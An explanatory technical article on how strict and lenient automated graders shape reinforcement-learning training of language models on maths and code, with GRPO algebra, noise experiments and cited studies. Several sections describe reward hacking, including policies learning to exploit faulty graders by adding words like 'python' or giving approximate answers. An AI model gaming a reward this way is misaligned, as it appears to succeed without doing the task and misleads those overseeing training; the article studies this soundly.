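# Strict and Lenient Automated Graders in Reinforcement Learning on Maths and Code

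## How a grader's verdict becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on problems whose answers a computer can check. The model attempts each problem several times, a program marks every attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. Developers use RLVR mainly for mathematics and programming, where a stored answer or a set of tests can replace a human marker. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies on marking errors, describes RLVR as the basis of most open reasoning models.

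The grader, which many papers call a verifier, is the program that marks the model's answers. A strict grader rejects some correct answers, often because they come in an unexpected form, and a lenient grader accepts some wrong ones. The training algorithm has no other information about which attempts were right, so both kinds of mistake directly affect what the model learns.

### One training step

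Researchers call the model being trained the policy and each complete answer sampled from it a rollout. In each training step, the policy receives problems that come with a reference answer or a test suite. It produces a group of rollouts for each problem, and these differ because the software picks each word partly at random. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a training run with 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions per step. Software then extracts the final answer from each rollout, usually from a box that the instructions ask for, or runs the rollout if it is a program. The grader turns the result into a score, typically 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and the algorithm uses the scores to update the policy.

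Errors can enter the reward before the grader compares anything. Some rollouts hit the length limit before they reach an answer, and these are penalised by default, even if the reasoning up to that point was sound. *DAPO* (2025), a report on an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, treats this penalty as noise in the reward. When the DAPO team left truncated rollouts out of the update, their baseline's score on AIME 2024, a high-school mathematics competition, rose from 30 to 36.

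### Why rules instead of a learned reward

The name RLVR comes from *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), a published recipe for turning a raw language model into an assistant. The standard method at the time was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a second neural network, the reward model, learns from people's preferences to score answers. *Tülu 3* kept the training objective but replaced the reward model with a simple checking function that gave 10 points for a verifiably correct answer and 0 otherwise. For GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the function compared the last number in the rollout with the reference. Earlier work had already used answer matching for mathematics alone, and *Tülu 3* made it one stage of a general training pipeline.

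The 8-billion-parameter model improved modestly on GSM8K, from 84.3% to 87.6%, while the 70-billion-parameter model stayed at 93.5%. Adding the reward model's score to the verified score gave worse results on GSM8K and noisier averages elsewhere.

DeepSeek made the approach famous a few months later. Its model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* gives two reasons for not using neural reward models for reasoning tasks. In large-scale training they are susceptible to reward hacking, where the policy gains reward by exploiting the scorer instead of solving the task. They also need retraining, which takes computing power and complicates the pipeline.

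The evidence for the first reason is a run in which the reward rose while performance on programming contests fell. That run used a reward model for general helpfulness, trained on preferences between pairs of chat answers. It shows what a biased learned scorer can do, but is weaker evidence about a model that only compares an answer with a reference. Rules can be exploited too. Mroueh (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that Lambert and colleagues saw reward hacking on instructions that a program could check, once they weakened the penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point.

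The preference for rule-based graders also limits which problems a model can train on. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its training problems because their correctness is hard to determine.

### Four kinds of grader

An exact-match grader accepts an answer only if it is the same string as the reference. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) gives the example of a reference answer (6 − e²)/(6e²). An exact-match grader rejects a rollout that ends in 1/e² − 1/6, even though the two expressions are equal. Practical graders for mathematics reduce such errors with hand-written rules about which expressions count as equal.

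A containment grader accepts any answer that contains the reference answer. If the reference is 12, it accepts "x = 12" and "12 cm", which is usually intended, but it also accepts "−12", which is wrong.

Graders check programs with unit tests, which run the submitted code on prepared inputs and check the outputs. MBPP, a collection of basic Python problems, has three tests per problem. A grader can reward a program only if it passes all of them or, as Plesner and colleagues do in their training runs, give a reward equal to the share passed.

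A model-based grader is a second language model that compares the rollout's answer with the reference and gives a verdict. DeepSeek prompted its earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, to write an analysis and then conclude "correct" or "incorrect", but used the verdicts to select examples for supervised training, not to reward rollouts. Model-based graders are more flexible than hand-written rules. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "3 hours" and "180 minutes", which rules often fail to match because they take little account of units or context.

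### Names for the errors

Every verdict falls into one of four cells. "Positive" means that the grader accepted the answer.

| | Answer is correct | Answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Grader accepts** | true positive (TP) | false positive (FP) |
| **Grader rejects** | false negative (FN) | true negative (TN) |

The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts, FP/(FP + TN). The false negative rate is the share of correct answers that it rejects, FN/(FN + TP). Recall is the share of correct answers accepted, so it equals 1 minus the false negative rate. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, TP/(TP + FP).

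Youden's index is J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate. A perfect grader has J = 1, and a grader whose verdicts carry no information has J = 0. Gupta and Joshi use it because it determines how much of the learning signal remains when errors are random.

A grader's precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, also depends on how often the policy is right. Suppose a grader accepts every correct answer and a fifth of the wrong ones. If the policy is right 37.5% of the time, 75% of the accepted answers are correct, but if it is right 5% of the time, only about 21% are. A precision figure measured on one model's answers therefore does not apply to a weaker or stronger model. The grader's two error rates do not depend directly on how often the policy is right, though they can still change if the policy starts to write different kinds of answers.

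All of these terms depend on what "correct" means. For most graders, it means the right final answer. Gupta and Joshi observe that if the designer also wants valid reasoning, a right answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive.

### Eight rollouts and three graders

The algorithm in most of this work is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, at first in combination with a learned reward model. Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains an additional network, about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO dispenses with that network and uses the average reward of the group as the expectation. Each rollout's advantage is its distance from that average, in units of the group's standard deviation:

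$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here r_i is the reward of rollout i, μ is the average reward in its group, and σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in a rollout receives that rollout's advantage. The update makes those tokens more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. A larger advantage, in either direction, produces a larger change, up to a limit on how much one update may change the policy.

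An invented problem asks for the side x, in centimetres, of a square with an area of 144 square centimetres. The reference answer is 12. The policy produces eight rollouts. Three are correct and end in "12", "x = 12" and "12 cm". The other five end in −12, 14, 24, 36 and 72.

A perfect grader accepts three of the eight rollouts. The mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625), or about 0.484. Each correct rollout gets (1 − 0.375)/0.484 = +1.29, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.375)/0.484 = −0.77. Exact match on the whole answer accepts only "12". Containment accepts all three correct answers but also accepts the wrong answer "−12".

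| Answer | Truth | Perfect grader | Exact match (strict) | Containment (lenient) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | correct | +1.29 | +2.65 | +1 |
| x = 12 | correct | +1.29 | −0.38 | +1 |
| 12 cm | correct | +1.29 | −0.38 | +1 |
| −12 | wrong | −0.77 | −0.38 | +1 |
| 14, 24, 36, 72 | wrong | −0.77 each | −0.38 each | −1 each |

Under the strict grader (exact match), the one accepted rollout is reinforced twice as strongly as it should be, and the other two correct rollouts are penalised as much as the wrong ones. Under the lenient grader (containment), the rollout with the sign error is reinforced as strongly as a correct solution. The strict grader made two mistakes here and the lenient grader made one, but this example does not settle which grader is worse.

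For rewards of 0 and 1, Mroueh simplifies the formula so that it depends only on p, the share of rollouts that the grader accepts. An accepted rollout gets an advantage of √((1 − p)/p), and a rejected one gets −√(p/(1 − p)). Neither expression contains a term for whether the answer is actually correct. The point values don't matter either. DAPO uses rewards of +1 and −1, which under GRPO produce the same advantages as 1 and 0, or 10 and 0. A designer who worries about false positives therefore can't offset them by penalizing rejected answers more heavily, at least while the reward has only two values.

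Part of the jump from 1.29 to 2.65 comes from dividing by the standard deviation. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identifies this division as a source of bias, because it changes a question's weight according to its difficulty. Its proposed variant, Dr. GRPO, only subtracts the mean. The lone accepted rollout then gets an advantage of 0.875, compared with 0.625 under a perfect grader. With Dr. GRPO, the advantages of the three correct rollouts add up to 1.875 under a perfect grader, and a grader's errors multiply that sum by exactly J. On this group, J is 1/3 for exact match, which reduces the sum to 0.625, and 0.8 for containment, which reduces it to 1.5.

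*What Broke & Why* (2026) explains the bias with a group that splits seven to one, whose small standard deviation inflates its advantages. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) measured the effect in five training runs with groups of eight. Among groups with mixed rewards, the average multiplier (1 divided by the standard deviation) was 2.84 for the hardest class of problems and 2.43 for the easy class. In this calculation, difficulty depends on the grader's acceptance rate. Exact match accepted one answer to the square problem instead of three, which raised the multiplier from 2.07 to 3.02, as if the problem had been much harder for the policy than it was.

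The inflation applies to single rollouts, however, not to the group's total. The positive advantages add up to 2.65 in the strict column, 3.87 in the perfect one and 4 in the lenient one. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives that, for large groups, a problem's total effect on the policy is proportional to √(p(1 − p)) under GRPO and to p(1 − p) under Dr. GRPO. Both are largest when p is one half and fall to zero as p approaches 0 or 1. GRPO favours very easy and very hard problems only in the sense that its total falls more slowly than Dr. GRPO's.

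### When all the rewards are the same

At the ends, learning from the reward stops. If the grader rejects all eight rollouts, every reward is 0, the mean is 0, and no rollout differs from it. If the grader accepts all eight, every reward is 1, the mean is 1, and again no rollout differs from it. The standard deviation is zero too, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator to keep the division defined, and every advantage comes out as zero. A grader that rejects everything and a grader that accepts everything thus teach the policy the same thing, which is nothing. (DeepSeek's reward also included points for format, so a group of wrong answers could still produce an update there, about layout.)

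Real graders sit between these extremes, but their errors change how often every rollout in a group gets the same verdict. Suppose that rollouts and grading errors are independent and that the policy solves a problem 37.5% of the time. A perfect grader gives all eight rollouts in a group the same verdict about 2% of the time. A strict grader that recognises a third of the correct answers raises that to 34%. On a problem that the policy solves 12.5% of the time, the same grader raises the share from 34% to 71%. Strictness damages the signal most on hard problems, where correct rollouts are already scarce.

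Leniency has a different effect on problems that the policy cannot solve. A perfect grader rejects every rollout, so the policy learns nothing, which is harmless. A grader that accepts a fifth of wrong answers gives mixed rewards in 83% of such groups, and the update from each of those groups reinforces a wrong answer. These figures are only a guide because they assume that grading errors are independent. Gupta and Joshi report that grading failures cluster within groups, which probably makes groups with uniform rewards more common than the figures suggest.

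Uniform groups still take up space in the batch, the set of problems behind one update. As the policy improves, every rollout succeeds on more of the problems, so fewer problems contribute and the combined update becomes smaller and noisier. DAPO addresses this with dynamic sampling, which drops every group whose answers are all accepted or all rejected and keeps sampling until the batch is full of mixed groups. When dynamic sampling was added as the last of five changes, the AIME 2024 score rose from 42 to 50, the largest gain in the series. In a separate test on a baseline setting, the run with dynamic sampling reached the same performance faster.

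Later papers are more critical of dynamic sampling. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that it used more compute and held accuracy back after about step 75. The paper suggests that the filter may remove the correct responses to a problem and leave the inferior ones. DAPO's rule keeps or drops whole groups, however, so the result may reflect a different implementation. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that DAPO's rule biases training towards problems of middling difficulty, because with a fixed group size, hard problems mostly yield uniform groups, which the filter discards.

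DAPO's filter uses the same verdicts as the reward. If the policy solves a problem in all 16 rollouts but a strict grader rejects every one, DAPO drops the group, just as it would for a problem far beyond the policy's ability. The reward log shows 16 rejections in either case, so someone has to read the rollouts to tell which occurred.

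## How much random grading error training tolerates

Grading errors are random if their probability depends only on whether the answer is correct. A grader with only random errors is equivalent to a perfect grader with some of its marks reversed by chance. Real graders' errors are rarely random (exact match rejects "12 cm" every time), but random errors are the easiest kind to study because researchers can create them at any rate by flipping a good grader's verdicts.

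### What survives the group average

Let f₊ be the false positive rate, f₋ the false negative rate, and r* the reward that a perfect grader would give, 1 or 0. A wrong answer earns a reward of 1 with probability f₊, so its expected reward is f₊. A correct answer earns 1 with probability 1 − f₋. The difference between the two is 1 − f₊ − f₋, which is J, so one formula covers both cases:

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = f_+ + J\,r^*$$

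GRPO and its variants then subtract the group's average reward. If the policy solves the problem with probability p, that average is f₊ + Jp in expectation, which leaves

$$(f_+ + J\,r^*) - (f_+ + Jp) = J\,(r^* - p)$$

With a perfect grader, the signal would be r* − p, so on average, random errors only shrink it by the factor J. The false positive rate drops out because it raises every rollout's expected reward by the same amount.

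Under Dr. GRPO, that is the only effect. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the noisy rewards, σ̃, so in a large group a correct rollout's expected advantage exceeds a wrong one's by J/σ̃. The division changes the size of the gap but not its sign.

### When most rewarded answers are wrong

Suppose a grader has a false positive rate of 10% and a false negative rate of 30%, so J is 0.6, and the policy solves a hard problem 5% of the time. Of 1,000 rollouts, 50 are correct, and the grader accepts 35 of them. It also accepts 95 of the 950 wrong ones. So 95 of the 130 rewarded answers, or 73%, are wrong.

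The expected update still points the right way, because the rejected rollouts count too. The average reward is 0.13, so each accepted rollout scores 0.87 above average and each rejected one 0.13 below. The 95 accepted wrong answers add up to +82.65, but the 855 rejected wrong answers add up to −111.15, for a net push of −28.5 against wrong answers. The correct answers get a net push of +28.5, exactly 0.6 of the +47.5 that a perfect grader would have given them.

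It also helps that random errors land on different wrong answers each time, so no particular mistake collects much reward. (A grader that accepted the same mistake every time would reinforce it, whatever its J.)

The policy, however, learns from groups of eight rollouts rather than 1,000 at a time. The table shows how the same grader performs on groups of that size if its errors are independent.

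| Rollouts that are correct | Rewarded answers that are wrong | Groups with a correct answer rewarded | Groups with only wrong answers rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13% | 97% | 2% |
| 20% | 36% | 70% | 16% |
| 5% | 73% | 25% | 42% |
| 1% | 93% | 5% | 54% |

On the hard problems in the last two rows, most of the groups that produce an update reinforce only wrong answers. Training moves in the right direction only when the updates from many groups accumulate, so hard problems need more rollouts or more steps than one would expect from J alone. A grader's J is enough to predict which way training will drift, but estimating how much sampling the drift will take also requires the policy's success rate.

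### Learning, standstill and collapse

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) uses this algebra to predict the outcome of whole training runs. It treats the policy's possible solutions to a problem as a fixed set of options, with each GRPO step moving probability towards the options that score above average. In this model, the sign of J alone determines the outcome. If J is above 0, the probability of a wrong answer falls towards zero. If J is 0, that probability has no systematic trend, and if J is below 0, it rises until wrong answers dominate. As long as J stays positive, grading errors affect only the speed of learning. At J = 0.5, the policy needs roughly twice as many steps as it would with a perfect grader.

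They tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba, on Python problems. A test suite supplied the true verdict for each rollout, and the software then flipped verdicts at random, independently for each rollout. They ran each setting five times, and each run made two passes over about 10,000 problems. The model solved 12.8% of the validation problems before training.

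| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Solved after training | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The boundary at J = 0 is clear, since training with a grader only slightly worse than a coin toss wiped out nearly all of the model's ability. Above zero, the gains roughly follow J. The runs stopped after 1,410 steps, so they can't confirm that noisy training eventually reaches the same accuracy as clean training, and Rad and colleagues leave that question open.

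In the two rows at J = 0.3, the grader that rejected 70% of correct programs did 1.4 points better than the one that accepted 70% of wrong programs. The standard deviation of the rewards offers a partial explanation. If every problem had a success rate of 12.8%, the strict grader would lower the standard deviation from 0.33 to 0.19, and the lenient one would raise it to 0.44. Since the gap in advantage is J/σ̃, it would be 2.3 times as large under the strict grader. But the strict grader would also reject all eight rollouts in 73% of groups, which would reduce its lead in the expected update to about 25%.

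On problems that the policy nearly always solves, the same calculation favours the lenient grader, which is consistent with the paper's own theory. Late in training, the error remaining after t steps shrinks like 1/t² if there are no false negatives, but only like 1/t if there are some. Rad and colleagues cite these rates to support their finding that false positives do more harm, but the rates imply the opposite. If random errors are unavoidable, evidence from a single comparison mildly favours strictness while the policy is still weak.

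### Errors that hit a whole group

In Rad's experiment, grading errors were drawn separately for each rollout. Plesner and colleagues tested whether it matters which verdicts are wrong together. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 MBPP problems and validated it on another 90. Each problem had 16 rollouts and three tests, which gave a grid of 48 pass-or-fail results, and each rollout's reward was the share of tests it passed. They flipped entries of this grid in one of four patterns and drew new flips each time a problem came up. The table gives the best validation reward at a flip rate of 10% for Qwen3 8B and for GLM4 9B, another open model.

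| What flips together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean rewards) | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| One test result of one rollout | 0.854 | 0.875 |
| All test results of one rollout | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| One test's results for all rollouts | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| The whole grid | 0.891 | 0.900 |

Flips affecting single rollouts lowered scores by about 3 to 5 points, compared with about 1 point or less for flips affecting the whole group. Most of the noisy settings had only one or two runs, so the sizes of these drops are uncertain, but the pattern appears in both models.

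The algebra of a whole-grid flip is simple. Every reward r becomes 1 − r, so the average μ becomes 1 − μ and the standard deviation stays the same. Each advantage keeps its size and changes its sign. If A is the clean advantage and the flip happens with probability p (here the flip rate), the expected advantage is

$$(1-p)\,A + p\,(-A) = (1-2p)\,A$$

A flip rate of 20% leaves 60% of the signal, and a rate of 30% leaves 40%. Both error rates equal p here, so 1 − 2p equals J. The scaling is exact only while the policy stays within the clipping limits on each update.

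All four patterns have the same expected rewards, so the difference must come from how the errors fall within a group. A whole-grid flip either preserves the ranking of the rollouts or exactly reverses it. It also keeps the advantages at zero when all the rollouts score the same. If all 16 fail every test, for example, the flip makes them all pass. Independent flips would give some of those 16 failures higher rewards than others, creating a false training signal. This plausibly explains the gap in the table, though Plesner and colleagues caution that the algebra doesn't prove which kind of noise is worse for the final model.

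They studied whole-grid flips most thoroughly, with three to six runs per rate. Clean training reached an average of 0.890 over two late checkpoints. The losses below are in percentage points.

| Flip rate | Change from clean training | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.6 | −3.0 to +1.8 |
| 20% | −0.6 | −2.9 to +1.8 |
| 30% | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.2 |
| 40% | −8.4 | −13.1 to −3.8 |

At a 50% flip rate, the runs diverged widely and averaged 0.355, below the untrained model's 0.487. Gupta and Joshi cite the study as showing that training tolerates flip rates up to 15%, but the current version of the paper includes more runs and does not give a threshold. At 20%, the data are compatible with a loss of almost 3 points. The intervals also reflect only the variation between training runs on the same 90 problems, not the uncertainty from choosing those problems.

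Two features of the set-up probably made noise easier to tolerate. Rollouts without a code block got a penalty of −0.25, which the software never corrupted, so every run kept one reliable source of reward. Early rollouts also often ran out of space before finishing, so some of the improvement came from learning to give an answer at all. Plesner and colleagues can't separate this improvement from better programming.

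### Two model-based graders

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the test runner with a language model that read the code and predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter grader, the best validation reward was 0.871, close to the 0.900 from clean training. With a 4-billion-parameter grader, it was 0.704. In that run, validation reward peaked early and then declined, while the reward from the grader kept rising.

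Both graders accepted more than 90% of correct results, and the smaller one had lower precision. The comparison shows that high recall is not enough for training to succeed, but it doesn't show that precision matters more than recall. Each grader judged the answers of the policy it had trained, and precision falls automatically when a policy gets worse, so the low precision in the 4B run may have been a cause of the policy's failure or a result of it. There was also only one run per grader.

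A second experiment looked like a cleaner test. The researchers varied the two error rates separately, in 25 combinations. For each group, one random draw decided whether every pass became a fail, and another decided whether every fail became a pass. If only the first happens, all results are fails. If only the second happens, all are passes. Either way the rewards are uniform and the group contributes nothing. If both happen, the advantages reverse. With false negative rate a and false positive rate b, the probabilities are

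- (1 − a)(1 − b) that the advantages are intact,
- ab that they are reversed,
- a + b − 2ab that they are all zero.

Swapping a and b changes none of these, so a sweep built this way can't show whether false positives or false negatives do more damage. Its authors now state that it doesn't establish a general preference for precision over recall. Rad's 1.4-point difference is the more direct evidence.

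### Why other experiments found larger losses

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems and flipped the rewards for every answer to some of the questions. With 40% of questions flipped, the model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards. With 50% flipped, training collapsed. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size from Meta, collapsed at a flip rate of 30%, where J is still 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

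El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026) found in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that moderate grading error rates greatly reduced performance. Their paper proposes a correction for known error rates, and the runs without it show how much the errors hurt training. The figures below are for Dr. GRPO, with grading errors drawn at random and independently for each rollout.

| Model and test | Clean | J = 0.7 | J = 0.3 |
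|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 74.33% | 69.40% | 62.21% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 65.69% | 59.84% | 50.18% |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 52.24% | 39.49% | 24.87% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 52.76% | 51.01% | 52.56% |

The worst case was Llama-3.2-1B at J = 0.1, which ended 30.7 points below its clean result.

Part of the difference comes from training length, since these runs all lasted ten passes over the data. If J = 0.1 means learning at a tenth of the speed, a run of that length will end far short of the clean result, even if a longer run would reach it. Rad's shorter runs fall short in the same way.

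El Mansouri's runs included a regularization penalty for moving away from the starting model. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that, with such a penalty, noisy rewards make final accuracy strictly lower than clean rewards do, however long training lasts. Training settles where the push from the reward balances the pull of the penalty, and noise weakens only the push, so training settles closer to the starting model. Rad's equations give the same result once they include such a penalty. The claim that noise affects only the speed of training holds without the penalty, which is how Rad, Plesner and Lv ran their experiments.

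El Mansouri and colleagues also removed clipping, the usual limit on how far one update can move the policy. Without clipping, a single misleading group can do more harm. In a short test of 50 steps with Llama-3.2-1B, restoring a standard form of clipping raised accuracy under noise by about 5 to 7 points. The test included no runs without noise, so some of that gain might come from better training in general rather than better resistance to noise.

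Tolerance also depends on the model, but the model family does not predict it. Lv and colleagues found Qwen robust and Llama fragile, whereas in El Mansouri's table Qwen3-4B lost 27 points at J = 0.3 and Llama-3.2-3B lost almost nothing. A small loss can also mean that clean training had added little. Lv and colleagues attribute robustness to reasoning ability acquired before reinforcement learning, and the base-rate example suggests a possible mechanism. At a flip rate of 30%, 89% of rewarded answers are wrong if the policy succeeds 5% of the time, but only 30% are wrong if it succeeds half the time. Qwen2.5-7B started at 5% and improved quickly even with noise, so it soon left the range where most rewarded answers are wrong, while a model that improves slowly stays in that range longer.

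*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) adds that tolerance depends on the subject as well as the model. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% of the labels corrupted, but their results on graph problems began to degrade at 50%, as Llama's did in mathematics and science. These percentages aren't comparable with flip rates, because a flipped reward can reward any wrong answer, while a wrong reference answer rewards only one particular wrong answer, which the policy may seldom produce. A wrong reference therefore mostly adds false negatives. The Llama runs in mathematics reached nearly the same training reward at every level of corruption, which suggests that the model was memorising the wrong labels.

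The studies also disagree about which random errors are serious. Lv and colleagues flipped whole questions because they expected flips of single rollouts to slow training without much effect on the final result. Plesner's results suggest that single-rollout flips are more serious. The choice of algorithm may explain some of the disagreement. Suppose all rollouts for a question are wrong and the flip rewards them all. Under GRPO the group has no effect on training, because every reward equals the group average. Lv used PPO, which doesn't compare rollouts with a group average and can reinforce every one of them, so whole-question flips are a harsher test under PPO.

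### Random rewards that improved Qwen

A further problem is that some Qwen models improve at mathematics even when the reward contains no information about the answer. Shao, Li and colleagues reported in *Spurious Rewards* (2025) that benchmark scores for Qwen2.5-Math, a version of Qwen specialised in mathematics, rose when the training rewards were wrong, and even when they were random. A random reward has J = 0, so by the algebra above it can't favour correct answers, and the improvement must come from something else.

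*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes such results to data contamination. If the benchmark's problems were in the model's original training data, the model may have memorised answers that almost any further training can bring out. The gain is then weak evidence about the reward or about reasoning.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that the cause is clipping, a part of the training algorithm. Under random rewards, they say, clipping makes the policy more confident in what it already tends to do, which can help a capable model even without contamination. Plesner and colleagues show algebraically how a meaningless reward can still affect training on average. At a flip rate of 50%, the expected update is zero inside the clipping limits, but outside them it pushes the policy back towards the one that produced the rollouts.

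*Mirage or Method?* (2025) also suggests that contamination is not the full explanation. It compared Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on tasks that suited each model to different degrees. With random rewards, both models improved on two kinds of task they already handled well, but Llama did not improve in mathematics, and neither model improved on difficult logic problems. Whether a model improved depended on how well it could already do the task.

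Another example is a run in Lv's study that rewarded only stock phrases of reasoning, such as "First I need to", whatever the answer. Each phrase added 0.025 to the reward, up to a total of 1. Qwen2.5-7B reached 70.21% on MATH-500, almost as high as with 40% of the rewards flipped, before its answers grew so long that they hit the length limit and accuracy fell.

Noise experiments therefore need a control run with random rewards, on the same model and the same test. In Rad's study, the model gained 0.6 points with random rewards (J = 0) and 8.0 with a perfect grader, so nearly all of the gain depended on the grader's verdicts. Lv's run at 50% flips is also such a control, and its collapse shows that the rewards still affected training at 40%. But since a reward for stock phrases reached 70%, a score of 72% under heavy noise mainly shows that noisy rewards can bring out what Qwen2.5-7B could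 already do. It is weak evidence about a model that has to learn something new. For Qwen2.5-Math the control is essential, preferably with test problems written after the model's release. Without it, a small loss under noise could mean either that training tolerated the errors or that it hardly depended on the grader.

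## What a model learns from a grader that errs consistently

When the reference answer is 12, an exact-match grader always rejects "12 cm" and a containment grader always accepts "−12". These errors are systematic, meaning that the grader makes the same mistake whenever the answer or the problem has a certain property.

Systematic errors don't average out the way random ones do. If a grader accepts every wrong answer that has a certain property, no rejections of similar answers offset those rewards, and more rollouts only make the incorrect training signal clearer.

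The rate of a systematic error also changes during training, whereas a random error rate stays where the experimenter set it. The false positive rate of a systematic error is the share of wrong answers that have the property that triggers it, and that share depends on the policy. If the property earns reward, the policy produces it more often, which raises the false positive rate. The policy can also drop a property that leads to rejection, and the false negative rate then falls. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) built such errors into a grader and tracked the results.

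### A grader with built-in faults

To measure the damage, the researchers chose a task that a program can grade perfectly. The task was to compute sums of three to six decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, from the problem generator Reasoning Gym. They trained two open models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps, with 64 new problems per step and four rollouts per problem. The faulty grader supplied the training rewards. A perfect grader scored the same rollouts, and its average score, the oracle reward, measured the policy's true performance.

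In the main experiments, each run had one kind of fault. Some graders rejected correct answers in a certain format or language, others accepted wrong answers that were numerically close or contained a certain word, and graders with random errors served as a comparison. The researchers distinguish three outcomes:

- Delay: the oracle reward lags behind clean training but eventually reaches a similar level.
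- Plateau: the oracle reward rises but stops well short of that level.
- Collapse: the oracle reward falls, sometimes almost to zero.

The table gives accuracy on 500 new problems after training. The untrained models scored 20.6% (Qwen) and 16.2% (OLMo).

| The grader's fault | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | – |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% | delay |
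| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% | delay |
| Rejects correct answers that contain a displayed formula | 85.2% | 93.0% | delay |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the reference | 69.2% | 54.3% | plateau |
| Accepts answers within 100% of the reference | 66.9% | 50.8% | plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | collapse |

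The main pattern held with three random seeds, with two other training algorithms and with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo.

"Delay" is too mild a word for OLMo's result under random rejection, since the model was still 13.5 points short when the run ended. OLMo's results also weaken the case for strictness under random errors. Both random graders in the table have J = 0.5. Qwen did slightly better with the strict one, as in Rad's experiment, but OLMo did 7.4 points better with the lenient one.

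### Accepting answers that are nearly right

Graders for numerical answers often allow some tolerance, because rounding makes exact equality too strict for many problems. The lenient grader in these experiments accepted an answer if its relative error was below a threshold τ:

$$\frac{|\text{answer} - \text{reference}|}{|\text{reference}|} < \tau$$

The correct answer to the sum above is 79.637. With τ = 0.1, the grader accepts anything between about 71.7 and 87.6. A policy could round each number to the nearest integer, get 332 − 994 + 741 = 79, and receive the full reward.

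Both models soon learned to give answers close to the correct one. By about step 50, the false positive rate had risen to nearly 1, so almost every wrong answer fell within the tolerance. From then on, nearly all rollouts earned the same reward, and the groups contained almost no differences to learn from. If the policy is right 60% of the time and the grader accepts 98% of its wrong answers, only about 3% of groups of four have mixed rewards, compared with 84% under a perfect grader. Even in those groups, the update only discourages answers outside the tolerance, because exact and approximate answers earn the same reward. Accuracy stalled for the rest of the run, while the reward from the faulty grader was close to perfect.

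Narrowing the tolerance from 100% to 10% raised final accuracy by only 2.3 points for Qwen and 3.5 for OLMo. The change made little difference because the policy could learn to give answers within either tolerance without calculating exactly.

The final scores also overstate how much the models learned from these graders. Untrained Qwen scores 53.3% rather than 20.6% when its sampling temperature is lowered, which makes its word choice less random. Part of its rise to 69.2% may reflect more consistent output rather than better arithmetic. Given 16 attempts per problem, OLMo solved fewer problems after training with the 10% tolerance (70.4%) than before training (at least 75.8%) or after clean training (96.2%).

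The researchers then halved the tolerance by allowing errors on only one side of the correct answer, either above or below. This grader accepts strictly fewer wrong answers than the symmetric one, so it starts with a lower false positive rate and a higher J. Models trained with it still did worse, especially OLMo, and what had been a plateau could become a collapse. The false positive rate again rose to nearly 1.

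Egashira and colleagues suggest that a one-sided tolerance pushes the policy to overestimate or underestimate systematically. This is plausible. Suppose the correct answer is 79.637, the grader accepts anything from there up to 87.6, and the policy's estimates scatter by a few units. If the estimates centre on the correct answer, about half fall below it and earn nothing. If they centre on 83, nearly all earn the reward. With a symmetric tolerance, an imprecise policy does best by centring its estimates on the correct answer, so the reward still pushes it in roughly the right direction. Where the accepted errors lay relative to the correct answer mattered more here than how many there were.

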